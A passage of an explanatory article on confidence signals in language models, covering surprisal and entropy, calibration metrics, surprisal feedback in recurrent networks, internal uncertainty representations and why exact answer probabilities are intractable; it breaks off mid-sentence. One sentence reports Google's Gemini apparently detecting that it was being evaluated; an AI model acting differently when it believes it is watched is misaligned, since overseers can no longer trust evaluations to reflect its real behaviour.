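# Giving language models and neural networks internal summaries of their confidence in their own outputs

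## What a confidence signal is and how it is judged

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a selection procedure picks one. The next step starts from the text with that token added but doesn't include the token's probability, so a token the network rated nearly certain is passed on in the same form as one it gave a 10% chance.

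A confidence signal is any number or vector, inside the network or attached to it, that summarises how likely the network's output is to be correct, or how likely the network was to produce it. Some researchers have proposed building such a signal into the network and updating it as the network runs, while others have looked inside trained networks for evidence of an existing one. Programs increasingly act on model output that no person reads first. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that such programs need some measure of confidence to decide whether to act, ask the user or stop.

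### How a language model writes

Qwen3-1.7B, the small open model that Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, examined, makes a convenient specimen. It has 28 blocks of computation stacked on top of each other. At each layer and each token position the network holds a vector of 2,048 numbers, its hidden state there. After the last block, a single linear map turns the hidden state at the latest position into one score, or logit, for each of about 152,000 tokens, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. In the notation of *Entropy-Gated Latent Recursion* (2026), slightly simplified:

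$$z_t = W\,\mathrm{LN}(h_t), \qquad p_t(v) = \frac{e^{z_{t,v}}}{\sum_u e^{z_{t,u}}}$$

Here $h_t$ is the final hidden state at position $t$, LN rescales it, and $W$ is a matrix with one row per token. The result $p_t$ is the next-token distribution, which gives the probability of every possible next token given the text so far. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws a token at random according to these probabilities.

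Most software hides this loop, but *Stochastic Thermodynamics for Autoregressive Generative Models* (2026) writes it out explicitly in code for an experiment with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. At each step, the code computes the logits, draws the next token, and records that token's log-probability from the same logits. GPT-2 receives the token but not the log-probability, which goes into the experimenters' data.

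A transformer, the architecture of most current language models, could in principle recover roughly how probable its last token was, because it keeps intermediate results from earlier positions that later positions can use. But nothing in the standard design makes it do so. It is also not clear that asking the model helps. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) tested whether a model's answers to questions about language predict its own string probabilities better than they predict those of another model with nearly identical knowledge, and found no evidence that they do. This result concerns what models report, and their hidden states may contain more information than they report.

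### Surprisal, entropy and the chance of being right

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and the next-token distribution is Canberra 0.7, Sydney 0.2, Melbourne 0.1. The surprisal of a token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it:

$$s(x_t) = -\log_2 p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit. Canberra has a surprisal of 0.51 bits, Sydney 2.32 and Melbourne 3.32. Entropy is the average surprisal that the distribution itself leads one to expect:

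$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log_2 p(v) = 0.7(0.51) + 0.2(2.32) + 0.1(3.32) \approx 1.16 \text{ bits}$$

Three equally likely cities would give an entropy of 1.58 bits, the maximum for three options, and a certain choice would give 0. (Many papers use natural logarithms, which turn the 1.16 bits in this example into 0.80.) Entropy can be computed before the draw, but surprisal only after it. If the draw is Sydney, its surprisal of 2.32 bits is higher than the 1.16 expected under the network's own distribution. The network then continues the text from "Sydney" without receiving that surprisal.

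Surprisal measures how unexpected the last token was, and entropy measures how spread out the probabilities for the next token are. A reader usually wants to know how likely the finished answer is to be correct. Either measure can be high when the answer is probably correct, or low when it is probably wrong. For example, when a model is asked for the capital of Australia, entropy may be high at the start of the answer only because "Canberra", "It is" and "The capital" are all good openings. According to the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), token probability mixes variation in wording with doubt about meaning.

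Token probabilities can be combined into a confidence score for a whole answer in several ways. The probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is the product of its token probabilities, $p(y \mid x) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$. This product shrinks with length, so ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35. Researchers therefore often take the geometric mean, which is 0.9 in this example, or use the lowest token probability, on the theory that one bad token may make the whole answer wrong. *Functional Entropy* (2026) uses both as scores for generated code.

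Such scores separated correct from incorrect answers poorly when Kazei put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B with greedy decoding. Correct answers averaged a geometric-mean probability of about 0.90 per token and incorrect ones about 0.86, and the two groups overlapped heavily. The five most confident wrong answers scored about 0.95. Refusals also scored high, because their wording can be very predictable. The test covered one small model, which graded its own answers, although a second grader with web search substantially agreed with it. Raw scores did better in *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026), a machine translation study that uses token probability and entropy as baselines because they were the best unsupervised methods on its dataset for flagging faulty tokens.

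### The probability of a text and the probability that it is true

In *Express Your Doubts*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Wagner and Abend (2025) argue that the weak results have a deeper cause than imperfect training. They distinguish three distributions over the same set of answers. A completion distribution matches how often people write each continuation. A response distribution favours the best answer to give. An event distribution gives the actual probabilities of events in the world.

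Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. A network trained to imitate text about coin tosses will reproduce the writers' habits, including any tendency to favor the word "heads". A network trained to guess the toss correctly should answer "heads" with probability 1, and will be right 60% of the time. If it drew its guesses from the true odds instead, it would be right only $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of the time. Neither network is trained to report the 0.6 probability of heads, which a user may well want.

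Earlier research found that language models tended to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom write that a banana is yellow. If a tenth of a population believes the Earth is flat, a model that mirrors that population will state this as fact in about one conversation in ten, regardless of the evidence.

Wagner and Abend conclude from this that a common complaint about models tuned to follow instructions rests on a "category error". Researchers regularly report that these models are overconfident, meaning that the probability of generating an answer exceeds the rate at which such answers are right. Wagner and Abend argue that a system trained to give the best response ought to concentrate its probability on that response, however doubtful it is. They recommend having the model state the probability as part of its output, but concede that current models often state poor ones.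 *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) gives a small example in which GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model gave valid answers to prompts about dice and cards, but their token probabilities did not match the theoretical odds.

The argument is persuasive about what training aims at, but it does not show that token probabilities are uninformative about truth. *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, by Kauf, Chersoni and colleagues, defends them as a way to tell "the actor won the award" from "the actor won the battle", which requires only knowing which sentence has the higher probability. Base models (models before instruction tuning) are also reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, according to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense. This is compatible with Wagner and Abend's framework, in which text and event probabilities coincide when writers have observed the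 outcome and report it faithfully. An answer key is about as close to that as text gets. Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback then damage calibration even where accuracy improves, as one would expect if they push the network from imitating text towards giving the best response. Token probability can therefore be used to build a signal of correctness, but researchers have to measure whether it works for a given model and task.

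### Four design choices

The mechanisms in this field range from a single number fed into a recurrent network to a direction in a transformer's hidden states. They can be compared on four choices.

1. What the signal is about. It may concern the last token, the next choice or the correctness of the finished answer. It may also concern the outcome distribution, which gives the probabilities of the possible final answers summed over all the ways the model could continue.
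2. Where it is computed. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) sorts methods by whether they use token probabilities, internal states or the model's own answers to questions about its reliability. Internal states can hold information about reliability that the output does not express, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) concludes from earlier work, much of it with probes (small classifiers trained on a frozen network's hidden states). The position in the text matters too. *CALIBER* (2026) stresses that position fixes what an estimate can draw on: before any reasoning, that is only the question.
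3. Whether it returns to the network. A score that goes only to a log can help a user or an outside program. A score that re-enters the network as input can change what the network writes next.
4. What it is trained on. Some signals need no training beyond next-token prediction, some use the network's own surprisal, and some need answers that someone has marked right or wrong. Srey, Nguyen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, show why the marked answers matter. They found that common uncertainty scores stop separating right from wrong when the scores carry little information about correctness, and they use a small number of labels, even noisy ones, to map raw scores onto truth.

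The geometric-mean probability in Kazei's experiment describes the text produced. It comes from the output layer, is not fed back into the network, and needs no separate training.

### Calibration and ranking

A signal is calibrated if, among the answers that receive confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ are correct. Answers given 70% confidence should be right 70% of the time. The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts $N$ answers into bins $B_m$ by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the size of the bins:

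$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The result depends on how one draws the bins. The Brier score avoids bins. It is the mean squared difference between each confidence $\hat p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (\hat p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning its expected value is lowest when the stated confidences equal the true probabilities. It rewards calibration and the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

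AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the answers, so the scores can be in bits, votes or arbitrary units.

For example, a model might give five right answers with confidences of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.94, and five wrong ones with confidences of 0.95, 0.93, 0.92, 0.91 and 0.90. The signal misorders only one of the 25 pairs of a right and a wrong answer (0.94 against 0.95), so its AUROC is 24/25, or 0.96. But the average confidence is 0.945 and the accuracy is 0.5. With bins a tenth wide, all ten answers fall in the top bin, so the ECE is the difference, 0.445.

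| Signal on the same ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original confidences | 0.445 | 0.426 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 for every answer | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Top five scores set to 0.8, the rest to 0.2 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.80 |

The constant signal beats the original on both ECE and Brier score but is useless for finding the errors. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) warns of this case. The last row relabels the scores using the known results, in which four of the top five answers are right and one of the rest is. Relabelling fixed the calibration but lost some of the fine ordering, which a smoother mapping would have preserved. It could not produce a ranking from the constant signal, because that signal gives every answer the same score.

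*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports the same pattern in trained models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and GLM-4 families, which have high ECE but strong discrimination. Correcting the scale can take little computation. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one fitted constant, was often the most effective remedy for miscalibrated classifiers.

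Signals with similarly low ECE can differ greatly in resolution, the part of the Brier score that measures how far accuracy at each confidence level departs from overall accuracy. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares stated confidence, an internal signal and a behavioural consensus signal. Their ECEs were 0.036, 0.037 and 0.043, which are statistically indistinguishable, though each figure comes from a somewhat different set of questions. The consensus signal had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence.

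Brier scores can also mislead in comparisons between models, because a more accurate model can get a lower (better) score even when both models always give the same confidence. If a model always gives confidence $q$ and is right a fraction $a$ of the time, its Brier score is $q^2 + a(1-2q)$, as *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) derives. At $q = 0.9$, raising accuracy from 50% to 80% lowers the score from 0.41 to 0.17.

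Researchers disagree about whether to prioritize calibration or AUROC. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment, since a user who sees "90%" needs such answers to be right about 90% of the time. They found no calibration figures in the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers AUROC because stated confidence is often on the wrong scale and agreement among a handful of samples can take only a few values. AUROC is the more natural starting point for signals inside a network, because a hidden-state vector or a surprisal in bits has no probability scale until someone fits one.

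Filtering out errors with a confidence signal can discard many correct answers, even when the signal's AUROC is well above 0.5. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a well-calibrated signal with an AUROC of 0.71, about the average in the literature it reviews. Withholding low-confidence answers until the error rate falls from 25% to 5% discards 52% of the correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the range the paper considers, about 28% are still discarded.

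## Feeding a network its own surprise at each step

The most direct way to give a network a confidence signal is to compute the surprisal of the last symbol and add it to the input of the next step. *Surprisal-Driven Feedback in Recurrent Networks* (Rocki, 2016) did this when most language models were recurrent networks. A recurrent network processes a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a hidden state from each step to the next, so anything it will need later has to fit into that state. Training already uses the gap between prediction and outcome as the error to reduce, but a network normally doesn't use that gap after training. Rocki's network receives it as an input both during and after training.

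### How surprisal enters the hidden state

A simple recurrent network computes its hidden state $h_t$ from the current symbol and the previous state:

$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$$

Here $x_t$ is a list of zeros with a single 1 marking which character arrived, and training sets the weights $W$, $U$ and $b$. Rocki's network first looks up the probability that its previous prediction, $p_{t-1}$, gave to that character, and then adds the resulting surprisal to the sum:

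$$s_t = -\log p_{t-1}(x_t), \qquad h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + V s_t + b)$$

The new state produces the next prediction, $p_t$, and the cycle repeats. Surprisal is a single number, so $V$ needs only one weight per hidden unit. If the network assigned a probability of 1 to the character that arrived, $s_t$ is zero and the update is the ordinary one.

The experiments used an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network with a separate memory $c_t$. Its gates, which take values between 0 and 1, control what the network erases from memory ($f_t$), writes to it ($i_t$) and outputs from it ($o_t$). Surprisal enters all three, as well as the candidate content $u_t$:

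$$\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + V_f s_t + b_f)\\
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + V_i s_t + b_i)\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + V_o s_t + b_o)\\
u_t &= \tanh(W_u x_t + U_u h_{t-1} + V_u s_t + b_u)\\
c_t &= (1-f_t)\odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot u_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)
\end{aligned}$$

The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. For example, if a write gate's other terms add up to 1 and its surprisal weight is −0.5 (both numbers are invented), the gate is 0.72 after a character with 0.1 bits of surprisal, and most of the new content goes into memory. After a character with 6 bits, the gate drops to 0.12. Training could equally make the weight positive, so that more of the new content goes into memory after surprising characters.

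Rocki gives the example of a timestamp in a Wikipedia file. The characters of the tag "timestamp" are easy to predict after the first few, but the preceding text doesn't determine the exact date that follows, so surprisal is low through the tag and high at the date. Rocki proposed that a network with access to this signal could distinguish predictable text from inherently unpredictable text and avoid spending effort on the digits.

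Surprisal alone doesn't fully distinguish a network's mistakes from unpredictable input. If ten digits are equally likely, even the best possible prediction gives the next digit a surprisal of 3.32 bits. A letter has the same surprisal if the network mistakenly gave it a 10% chance and put 90% on another letter. The entropy of the network's prediction was 3.32 bits for the digit but 0.47 bits for the letter. Rocki's network receives only the surprisal, though its previous hidden state may carry some information about the entropy.

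The extra input contains no new information. The previous prediction is a function of $h_{t-1}$, so $s_t$ is a function of $h_{t-1}$ and $x_t$, and the network already has both. But to compute $s_t$ itself, the network would have to score every character, normalise the scores, pick out one of them and take its logarithm, all within one update. Any benefit from the feedback therefore comes from saving this computation, which a deeper network might be able to do without it.

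### The enwik8 result

Rocki tested the idea on enwik8, the first 100 million bytes of an English Wikipedia dump, including its XML markup. He trained the network on the first 90% and tested it on the last 5%, keeping its weights fixed during the test. The score is the average surprisal of the test text in bits per character, and lower is better.

| Network | Bits per character |
|---|---|
| Standard LSTM (Rocki's implementation) | 1.45 |
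| Recurrent Highway Networks | 1.42 |
| Array LSTM | 1.40 |
| LSTM with surprisal feedback | 1.39 |
| Hypernetworks | 1.38 |
| LSTM with surprisal feedback and Zoneout | 1.37 |

The most informative comparison is between 1.45 and 1.39, a gain of about 4%, because Rocki implemented both networks. Rocki wrote that the feedback LSTM beat every other method even without a regulariser (a device against overfitting), but Hypernetworks did slightly better. The best score needed Zoneout, a regulariser that randomly leaves some hidden units unchanged, and there is no standard LSTM with Zoneout for comparison. Each network has only one score, so it is hard to say how much the results would change if someone repeated the training.

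This result was competitive in 2016, but transformers have since replaced LSTMs in language modelling. Rocki tested the network on predicting text that people wrote. He didn't have it generate text, and didn't test whether surprisal could identify wrong answers. He also left open what the feedback should consist of, and whether the network should add it to its other inputs or multiply them by it.

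Other methods use surprisal differently. *Surprisal-Triggered Conditional Computation with Neural Networks* (2020) cites surprisal-driven zoneout, which Rocki developed with Kornuta and Maharaj, and a 2019 technique by Alpay, Abawi and Wermter that uses surprisal to preserve a recurrent network's activations. *Recoding latent sentence representations* (2021) treats surprisal as an error to correct. Once the next word arrives, the method moves the hidden state a small step in the direction that would have made that word more probable, and passes the corrected state on. The method can't use the corrected state to redo the prediction it has just scored, because the correction already uses the word being predicted. When a model writes its own text, there is no true next word, so the correction would pull the state towards the sampled word even if that word was a mistake.

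### Proposals on the alignment forums

On the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, the closest proposal to per-step self-evaluation appears to be *An explanation for every token*, though it uses a second language model to do the evaluation. A program shows this second model the leading candidates for the next token, and the model picks one and explains its choice. This replaces drawing the token at random.

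One commenter asked whether these explanations would be any more faithful than ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its steps before answering. The commenter suggested testing this with a known trap, a prompt whose earlier answers are all "A", which can bias a model's answer without the bias showing in its stated reasons. The post's author tried this, using GPT-4 to choose between candidates from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The original prompts were too long because the second model needs a copy of the whole prompt for every candidate. The author shortened them and allowed only two candidates, but found no example that perfectly reproduced the original kind of mistake.

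The method requires extra computation because a second, larger model has to run at every token. A more basic problem is that GPT-4's reason for ranking one token above another is not evidence about what text-davinci-003 computed. The method therefore provides a separate assessment of the text but does not reveal the first network's confidence.

Language models may develop self-evaluation without anyone adding it, according to *A case for LLMs as self predictors*, a LessWrong post. It treats a model's outputs as actions that create a feedback loop between its predictions and its surroundings. Its author argues that metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) tends to arise in any intelligent system that has to model other agents who are modelling it in turn. He or she supports this with game theory and with the behaviour of Google's Gemini when it appeared to detect that it was being evaluated.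 This evidence makes the idea plausible but does not locate any signal in a network.

### Whether a transformer needs the extra input

A transformer could in principle compute its own surprisal from the intermediate results it keeps. The upper layers at the previous position hold something close to the final prediction, so the upper layers at the new position could compare that prediction with the token that arrived. This estimate would be approximate, because the exact probability appears only after the last layer, where later positions can't retrieve it.

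Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for such a version, mostly in Meta's open model Llama-3.1-70B. In one experiment they fixed a context, recorded the next-token distribution and its entropy $H$, appended a single token, and measured the entropy $H'$ of the distribution that followed. They appended tokens from twenty different ranks, from the most probable downwards, to vary the surprisal $S$ of the last token while keeping the context fixed. They did this for 20 chat prompts with the instruction-tuned model, and for 50 passages of web text with both that model and the base model.

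The change in entropy was roughly proportional to how far the token's surprisal exceeded expectation:

$$\frac{H'-H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S-H}{H} + \beta$$

In the earlier example with Australian cities, the entropy was 1.16 bits. The surprisal of "Sydney", 2.32 bits, is 100% above that, and the surprisal of "Canberra", 0.51 bits, is 56% below it. The fit therefore predicts a wider spread of probabilities after "Sydney" and, if $\beta$ is near zero, a narrower one after "Canberra". This measure also handles Rocki's timestamps better than raw surprisal does, because a digit drawn from ten equally likely ones has no excess surprisal.

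The slope $a$ was similar in all three conditions, but the constant $\beta$ was near zero on web text and strongly negative in the chat format. The first term averages to zero for tokens drawn from the model's own distribution, so $\beta$ gives the typical change. In the chat format, then, the model's next distribution narrows even when the last token was exactly as surprising as expected.

This correlation could arise even if the network computed no surprisal, because an unlikely word often leaves more possible continuations, which raises entropy. To test this, Asvin G. and Lindsey intervened on the hidden states directly. They grouped hidden states by the surprisal of the incoming token, averaged each group, and pushed the activations in the first 40 of the model's 80 layers towards one of these averages. Pushing towards high surprisal raised the output entropy and pushing towards low surprisal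 reduced it, by roughly as much as entropy differed between the groups.

The hidden states also contained an ordered representation of the entropy of the coming prediction, but pushing the states along it across a range of 0.93 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) changed output entropy by only 0.04 nats on chat text and 0.06 on web text. The two interventions used different layers and strengths, so the comparison is not exact, but the difference is large. A network may make little use of a confidence signal even when that signal is easy to decode.

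At least one large transformer, then, forms a version of Rocki's input without being given it. That weakens the case for supplying the input explicitly, especially since the original gain came from a shallower kind of network that had to do the whole computation in one update. An explicit surprisal input might still help because it would be exact, but Asvin G. and Lindsey did not train a transformer with one. They leave open how the internal representation changes the output entropy, and they did not test whether it predicts correct answers.

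It may not do so cleanly, because entropy also depends on who wrote the text. Five instruction-tuned models answered the same 20 questions, and each had its lowest entropy on its own answers. The base version of Llama did not show this effect. The effect was roughly zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. An entropy score would therefore tend to favour a model's own wrong answer over an equally wrong answer from another source. The directions that represent surprisal and entropy in a model's own text are also nearly orthogonal to the corresponding directions in other text, so a detector fitted on web pages may fail on generated answers.

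The internal surprise signal also does not seem to drive what the model reports. In another test, the model had to judge whether the experimenters had written the opening of its answer. Replacing the stored representation of the user's question could reverse its judgment, apparently because the model compares the topic it had settled on with what the answer contains. When Asvin G. and Lindsey applied only the part of that change along the entropy and surprise directions, the judgment stayed the same. The rest of the change reproduced the full effect. This is consistent with the results of Song, Hu and Mahowald, who did not find that models have privileged access to their own string probabilities when asked.

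Surprisal at one token is also a narrow measure of how well a network is doing. *The Value Axis* (2026) describes a broader signal in Qwen3-8B, a direction in the hidden states that tracks how likely the current strategy is to succeed. Activations along this direction differ between high and low stated confidence, between attempts with and without backtracking, and between correct and corrupted code. Pushing the model towards high values suppressed self-correction, so artificially raising such a signal might stop a network from catching its own errors.

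### Returning the signal from outside

Software around the model can also return the signal without any change to the network. Correa and de Matos (2025), in *Entropy-Guided Loop*, do so in text. Both work for a company, Monostate, and the evaluation is their own. OpenAI's small 4.1-mini model writes a draft, and a program collects the probability of each chosen token and of its leading alternatives. The program asks for a revision if any of three conditions holds:

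- the perplexity of the draft, which is the exponential of its average surprisal in nats, exceeds 1.4
- the entropy at some token, computed over the leading alternatives only, exceeds 1.5 nats
- at least three tokens had a probability below 0.5

The model then receives the question, its draft and an uncertainty report, which lists the doubtful tokens with their probabilities, the alternatives and three tokens of context on either side. In one example, the question was whether artificial general intelligence is likely by 2030. The draft chose "likely" with a probability of 28%, against 25% for "unlikely" and 20% for "possible", and the entropy of 1.56 nats triggered a revision. The revised answer acknowledged the uncertainty. Here token probability does reflect doubt about meaning, since the alternatives are different claims rather than different wordings of the same claim.

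On a curated set of technical and open-ended questions, human raters scored the single-pass answers at 78.3% of the quality of a reasoning model's answers. The loop revised 31% of answers and raised the score to 94.7%, at about a third of the reasoning model's cost. Leaving the alternatives out of the report reduced the score to 89.8%, which suggests that the report's details matter. But the model was never tested on revising the same drafts without a report, so part of the gain may come from the second attempt itself.

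Some of the supporting figures don't fit together. Of 50,000 tokens, more than 10% had a probability below 0.4. The average draft of 30 tokens would then contain about three such tokens, enough to trigger a revision. This is hard to reconcile with a revision rate of 31% unless the doubtful tokens cluster in a few answers. The reported calibration error of 0.088 is the plain sum of the gaps in five bins. The usual definition weights the gaps by the number of tokens, which gives about 0.02. Correa and de Matos also list response times of 6 to 110 seconds for the loop and 5 to 12 for the reasoning model, so the loop can save money but take much longer. The loop is cheap and worth testing independently, but these results are not strong evidence for it.

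A forum post on entropy control describes feeding the signal to the sampler instead of the model. At each token, a controller compares the entropy with a target and can adjust the temperature, which flattens or sharpens the distribution, and a cut-off that removes improbable tokens. On 200 mathematics problems, a small Qwen model solved 120 without a controller and 127 with the best of nine controllers. That difference is well within chance, particularly after picking the best of nine. Seven of the nine did worse than no controller, including all six that adjusted temperature. The author's likely explanation for the temperature results is that changing the temperature changes the entropy being measured, so the controller partly reacts to its own adjustments.

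Another external check needs no second pass. *What does a language model model?*, a post on a researcher's blog, discusses a 2026 method that compares two consecutive steps. By the rules of probability,

$$p(x \mid c) = \frac{p(c,x)}{p(c)}, \qquad p(y \mid c,x) = \frac{p(c,x,y)}{p(c,x)}$$

for a context $c$ followed by tokens $x$ and $y$. The probability $p(c,x)$ is on top in the first step and underneath in the second. If one reads the logits as log-probabilities of whole sequences, the logit of $x$ should match the logarithm of the next step's softmax denominator, and a mismatch marks $x$ as doubtful. Ordinary training doesn't enforce the match, however. Adding the same constant to every logit at one step leaves all the probabilities unchanged but alters the comparison. Whether the mismatch tracks errors is therefore an empirical question.

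### Drift on the model's own text

All of these methods use surprisal or entropy while the model is writing, and neither keeps a fixed meaning as a text grows. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compared a model's average surprisal on its own text with its average surprisal on human text, position by position:

$$H_t = \mathbb{E}_{\hat y \sim \hat p}\left[-\log \hat p(\hat y_t \mid \hat y_{<t})\right], \qquad L_t = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p^*}\left[-\log \hat p(y_t \mid y_{<t})\right]$$

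A model $\hat p$ is entropy-calibrated if its entropy over the whole text it generates equals its log loss over whole texts from the human distribution $p^*$. This differs from the calibration of answers, and a model could have either property without the other.

The experiments covered four families of base models, with up to 72 billion parameters, on encyclopedia articles, stories and code. Surprisal stayed level or fell slightly over as many as 1,024 tokens of human text, but it kept rising on text the models had generated themselves. Each small error becomes part of the context for the next prediction, and the text gradually moves away from anything the model saw in training.

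Larger models barely improve on this for prose. Cao and colleagues explain why with a simplified model that goes off course whenever it produces a token it saw only once in training. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common token is proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, the chance of producing such a token is proportional to $m^{1/\alpha-1}$, where $m$ is the number of training tokens. Code has an $\alpha$ of about 1.5, so a thousandfold increase in data cuts this chance to a tenth. For prose, $\alpha$ is close to 1, so more data hardly helps. The measured trends were similar, although three datasets are too few to confirm the explanation.

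Sampling settings can reverse the drift. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that base Llama's entropy fell over the course of a text at low temperature, as their formula predicts, because the sampler keeps choosing tokens with less surprisal than expected. At a temperature of 1, entropy looked roughly flat in their 20 samples, whereas Cao and colleagues saw it rise in 5,000. A slow trend is easier to detect in the larger sample. Instruction tuning also lowers entropy, and in the largest models it lowers it below the level that human text would justify.

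A fixed threshold such as 1.5 nats will therefore flag different proportions of tokens early and late in a text, and whether the proportion rises or falls depends on the model and its settings. Part of a rise in entropy reflects a real decline in quality, because errors accumulate as entropy rises. A fall in entropy at low temperature is harder to interpret, because the sampler can cause it whether or not the text is correct. A network with Rocki's feedback would have the same problem, because it learned its surprisal weights on human text, where average surprisal is steady.

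Cao and colleagues prove that, in principle, one can remove the drift without making the model worse at predicting human text. Their method adjusts each candidate token's probability according to its future entropy, the total surprisal expected over the rest of the text if the model picks that token. Estimating future entropy requires sampling many continuations from each candidate. The full procedure would also need a separate trained predictor for every candidate at every step, and they describe it as impractical.

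## Why the exact probability of an answer is out of reach

The future entropy in Cao and colleagues' method is expensive because it depends on everything the model might still write. The probability that the model will end up giving a particular answer has the same problem. Let $x$ be the text so far, $c$ a possible continuation up to the end of the response, and $R(c)$ the final answer it contains. The probability of ending with answer $a$ is

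$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{c\,:\,R(c)=a} p(c \mid x)$$

Here $p(c \mid x)$ is the product of the token probabilities in the continuation $c$. The outcome distribution consists of $P(a \mid x)$ for every possible answer $a$. "Canberra" and "It is Canberra" are the same outcome in this distribution, which must also include a category for continuations that never reach an answer. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) includes such a category when it converts the probabilities of continuations into probabilities of scientific states.

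The probability of the answer tokens after the model has written its reasoning is a poor substitute for the sum, because the reasoning has usually settled the answer by then. If half of a model's attempts at a problem lead to 12 and half lead to 15, the model may still assign a probability near 1 to the answer in each attempt. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) identifies this as a source of overconfidence, since the probability depends on a line of reasoning that could have gone differently.

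### A tree with two branches

Suppose a model's first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A the final answer is right half the time, and after B it is right 90% of the time. Before the first token, the chance of a right answer is

$$0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.66$$

Greedy decoding picks A, the likelier token, and the chance falls to 0.5. B has a higher surprisal (1.32 bits against 0.74) but leaves a better chance. A network like Rocki's, which receives only the surprisal of its last token, would get a worse score for choosing B.

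The same calculation works at any point in any response. Let $V(x)$, the value of $x$, be the chance that the finished answer will be right, given the text so far. Every continuation begins with exactly one next token, so one can sort the sum by that token and take its probability outside:

$$V(x) = \sum_v p(v \mid x)\, V(xv)$$

Here $xv$ is the text with token $v$ added. A finished response has a value of 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The value of any other node in the tree is the average of its children's values, weighted by their probabilities. The same rule gives the probability of each particular answer, and therefore the whole outcome distribution.

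Sampling a token therefore also leaves the value unchanged on average, although individual tokens can change it a lot. In the example, the value falls by 0.16 after A and rises by 0.24 after B, and $0.6(-0.16) + 0.4(0.24) = 0$. Greedy decoding, however, can systematically lower the value, as it does here. The value also depends on sampling settings such as temperature, which change the probabilities in the sum.

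### The size of the sum

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are $50{,}000^{20}$, or about $10^{94}$, possible sequences of 20 tokens. Even a simple question about a model's output can require a sum over all possible sequences. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the probability that a text of fixed length ends in the word "love", which depends on every way of filling the earlier positions.

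The calculation is hard because there are many sequences and a program cannot merge them. A language model's prediction can depend on every earlier token, so no two branches are sure to have the same future. A Markov chain has just as many sequences, but its next token depends only on the last one, so a program can merge all the sequences that end in the same token and keep one running total per token. According to Boyd, Showalter and colleagues (2022) in *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, finding the probability of a given token $K$ steps ahead takes on the order of $KV^2$ operations for a Markov chain with $V$ tokens, and $V^{K-1}$ for a neural model. For 20 steps and 50,000 tokens, the Markov chain needs about $5 \times 10^{10}$ operations, which is feasible.

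### What the hardness results prove

*Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) shows that no efficient method can compute the sum for every model, unless a large class of problems that computer scientists believe to be hard turns out to be easy. The proof uses the problem of counting the ways to set $m$ variables to true or false that make a logical formula true. This problem is #P-hard, which means that an efficient way to solve it would also give an efficient way to solve every other problem of counting solutions that an efficient program can recognise.

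Pachet and Roy build a model for each formula. The model writes $m$ random bits, each 0 or 1 with probability one half, which stand for an assignment. If the assignment makes the formula true, the model ends the text immediately. Otherwise it writes one more symbol first. The probability that the text ends right after the bits is

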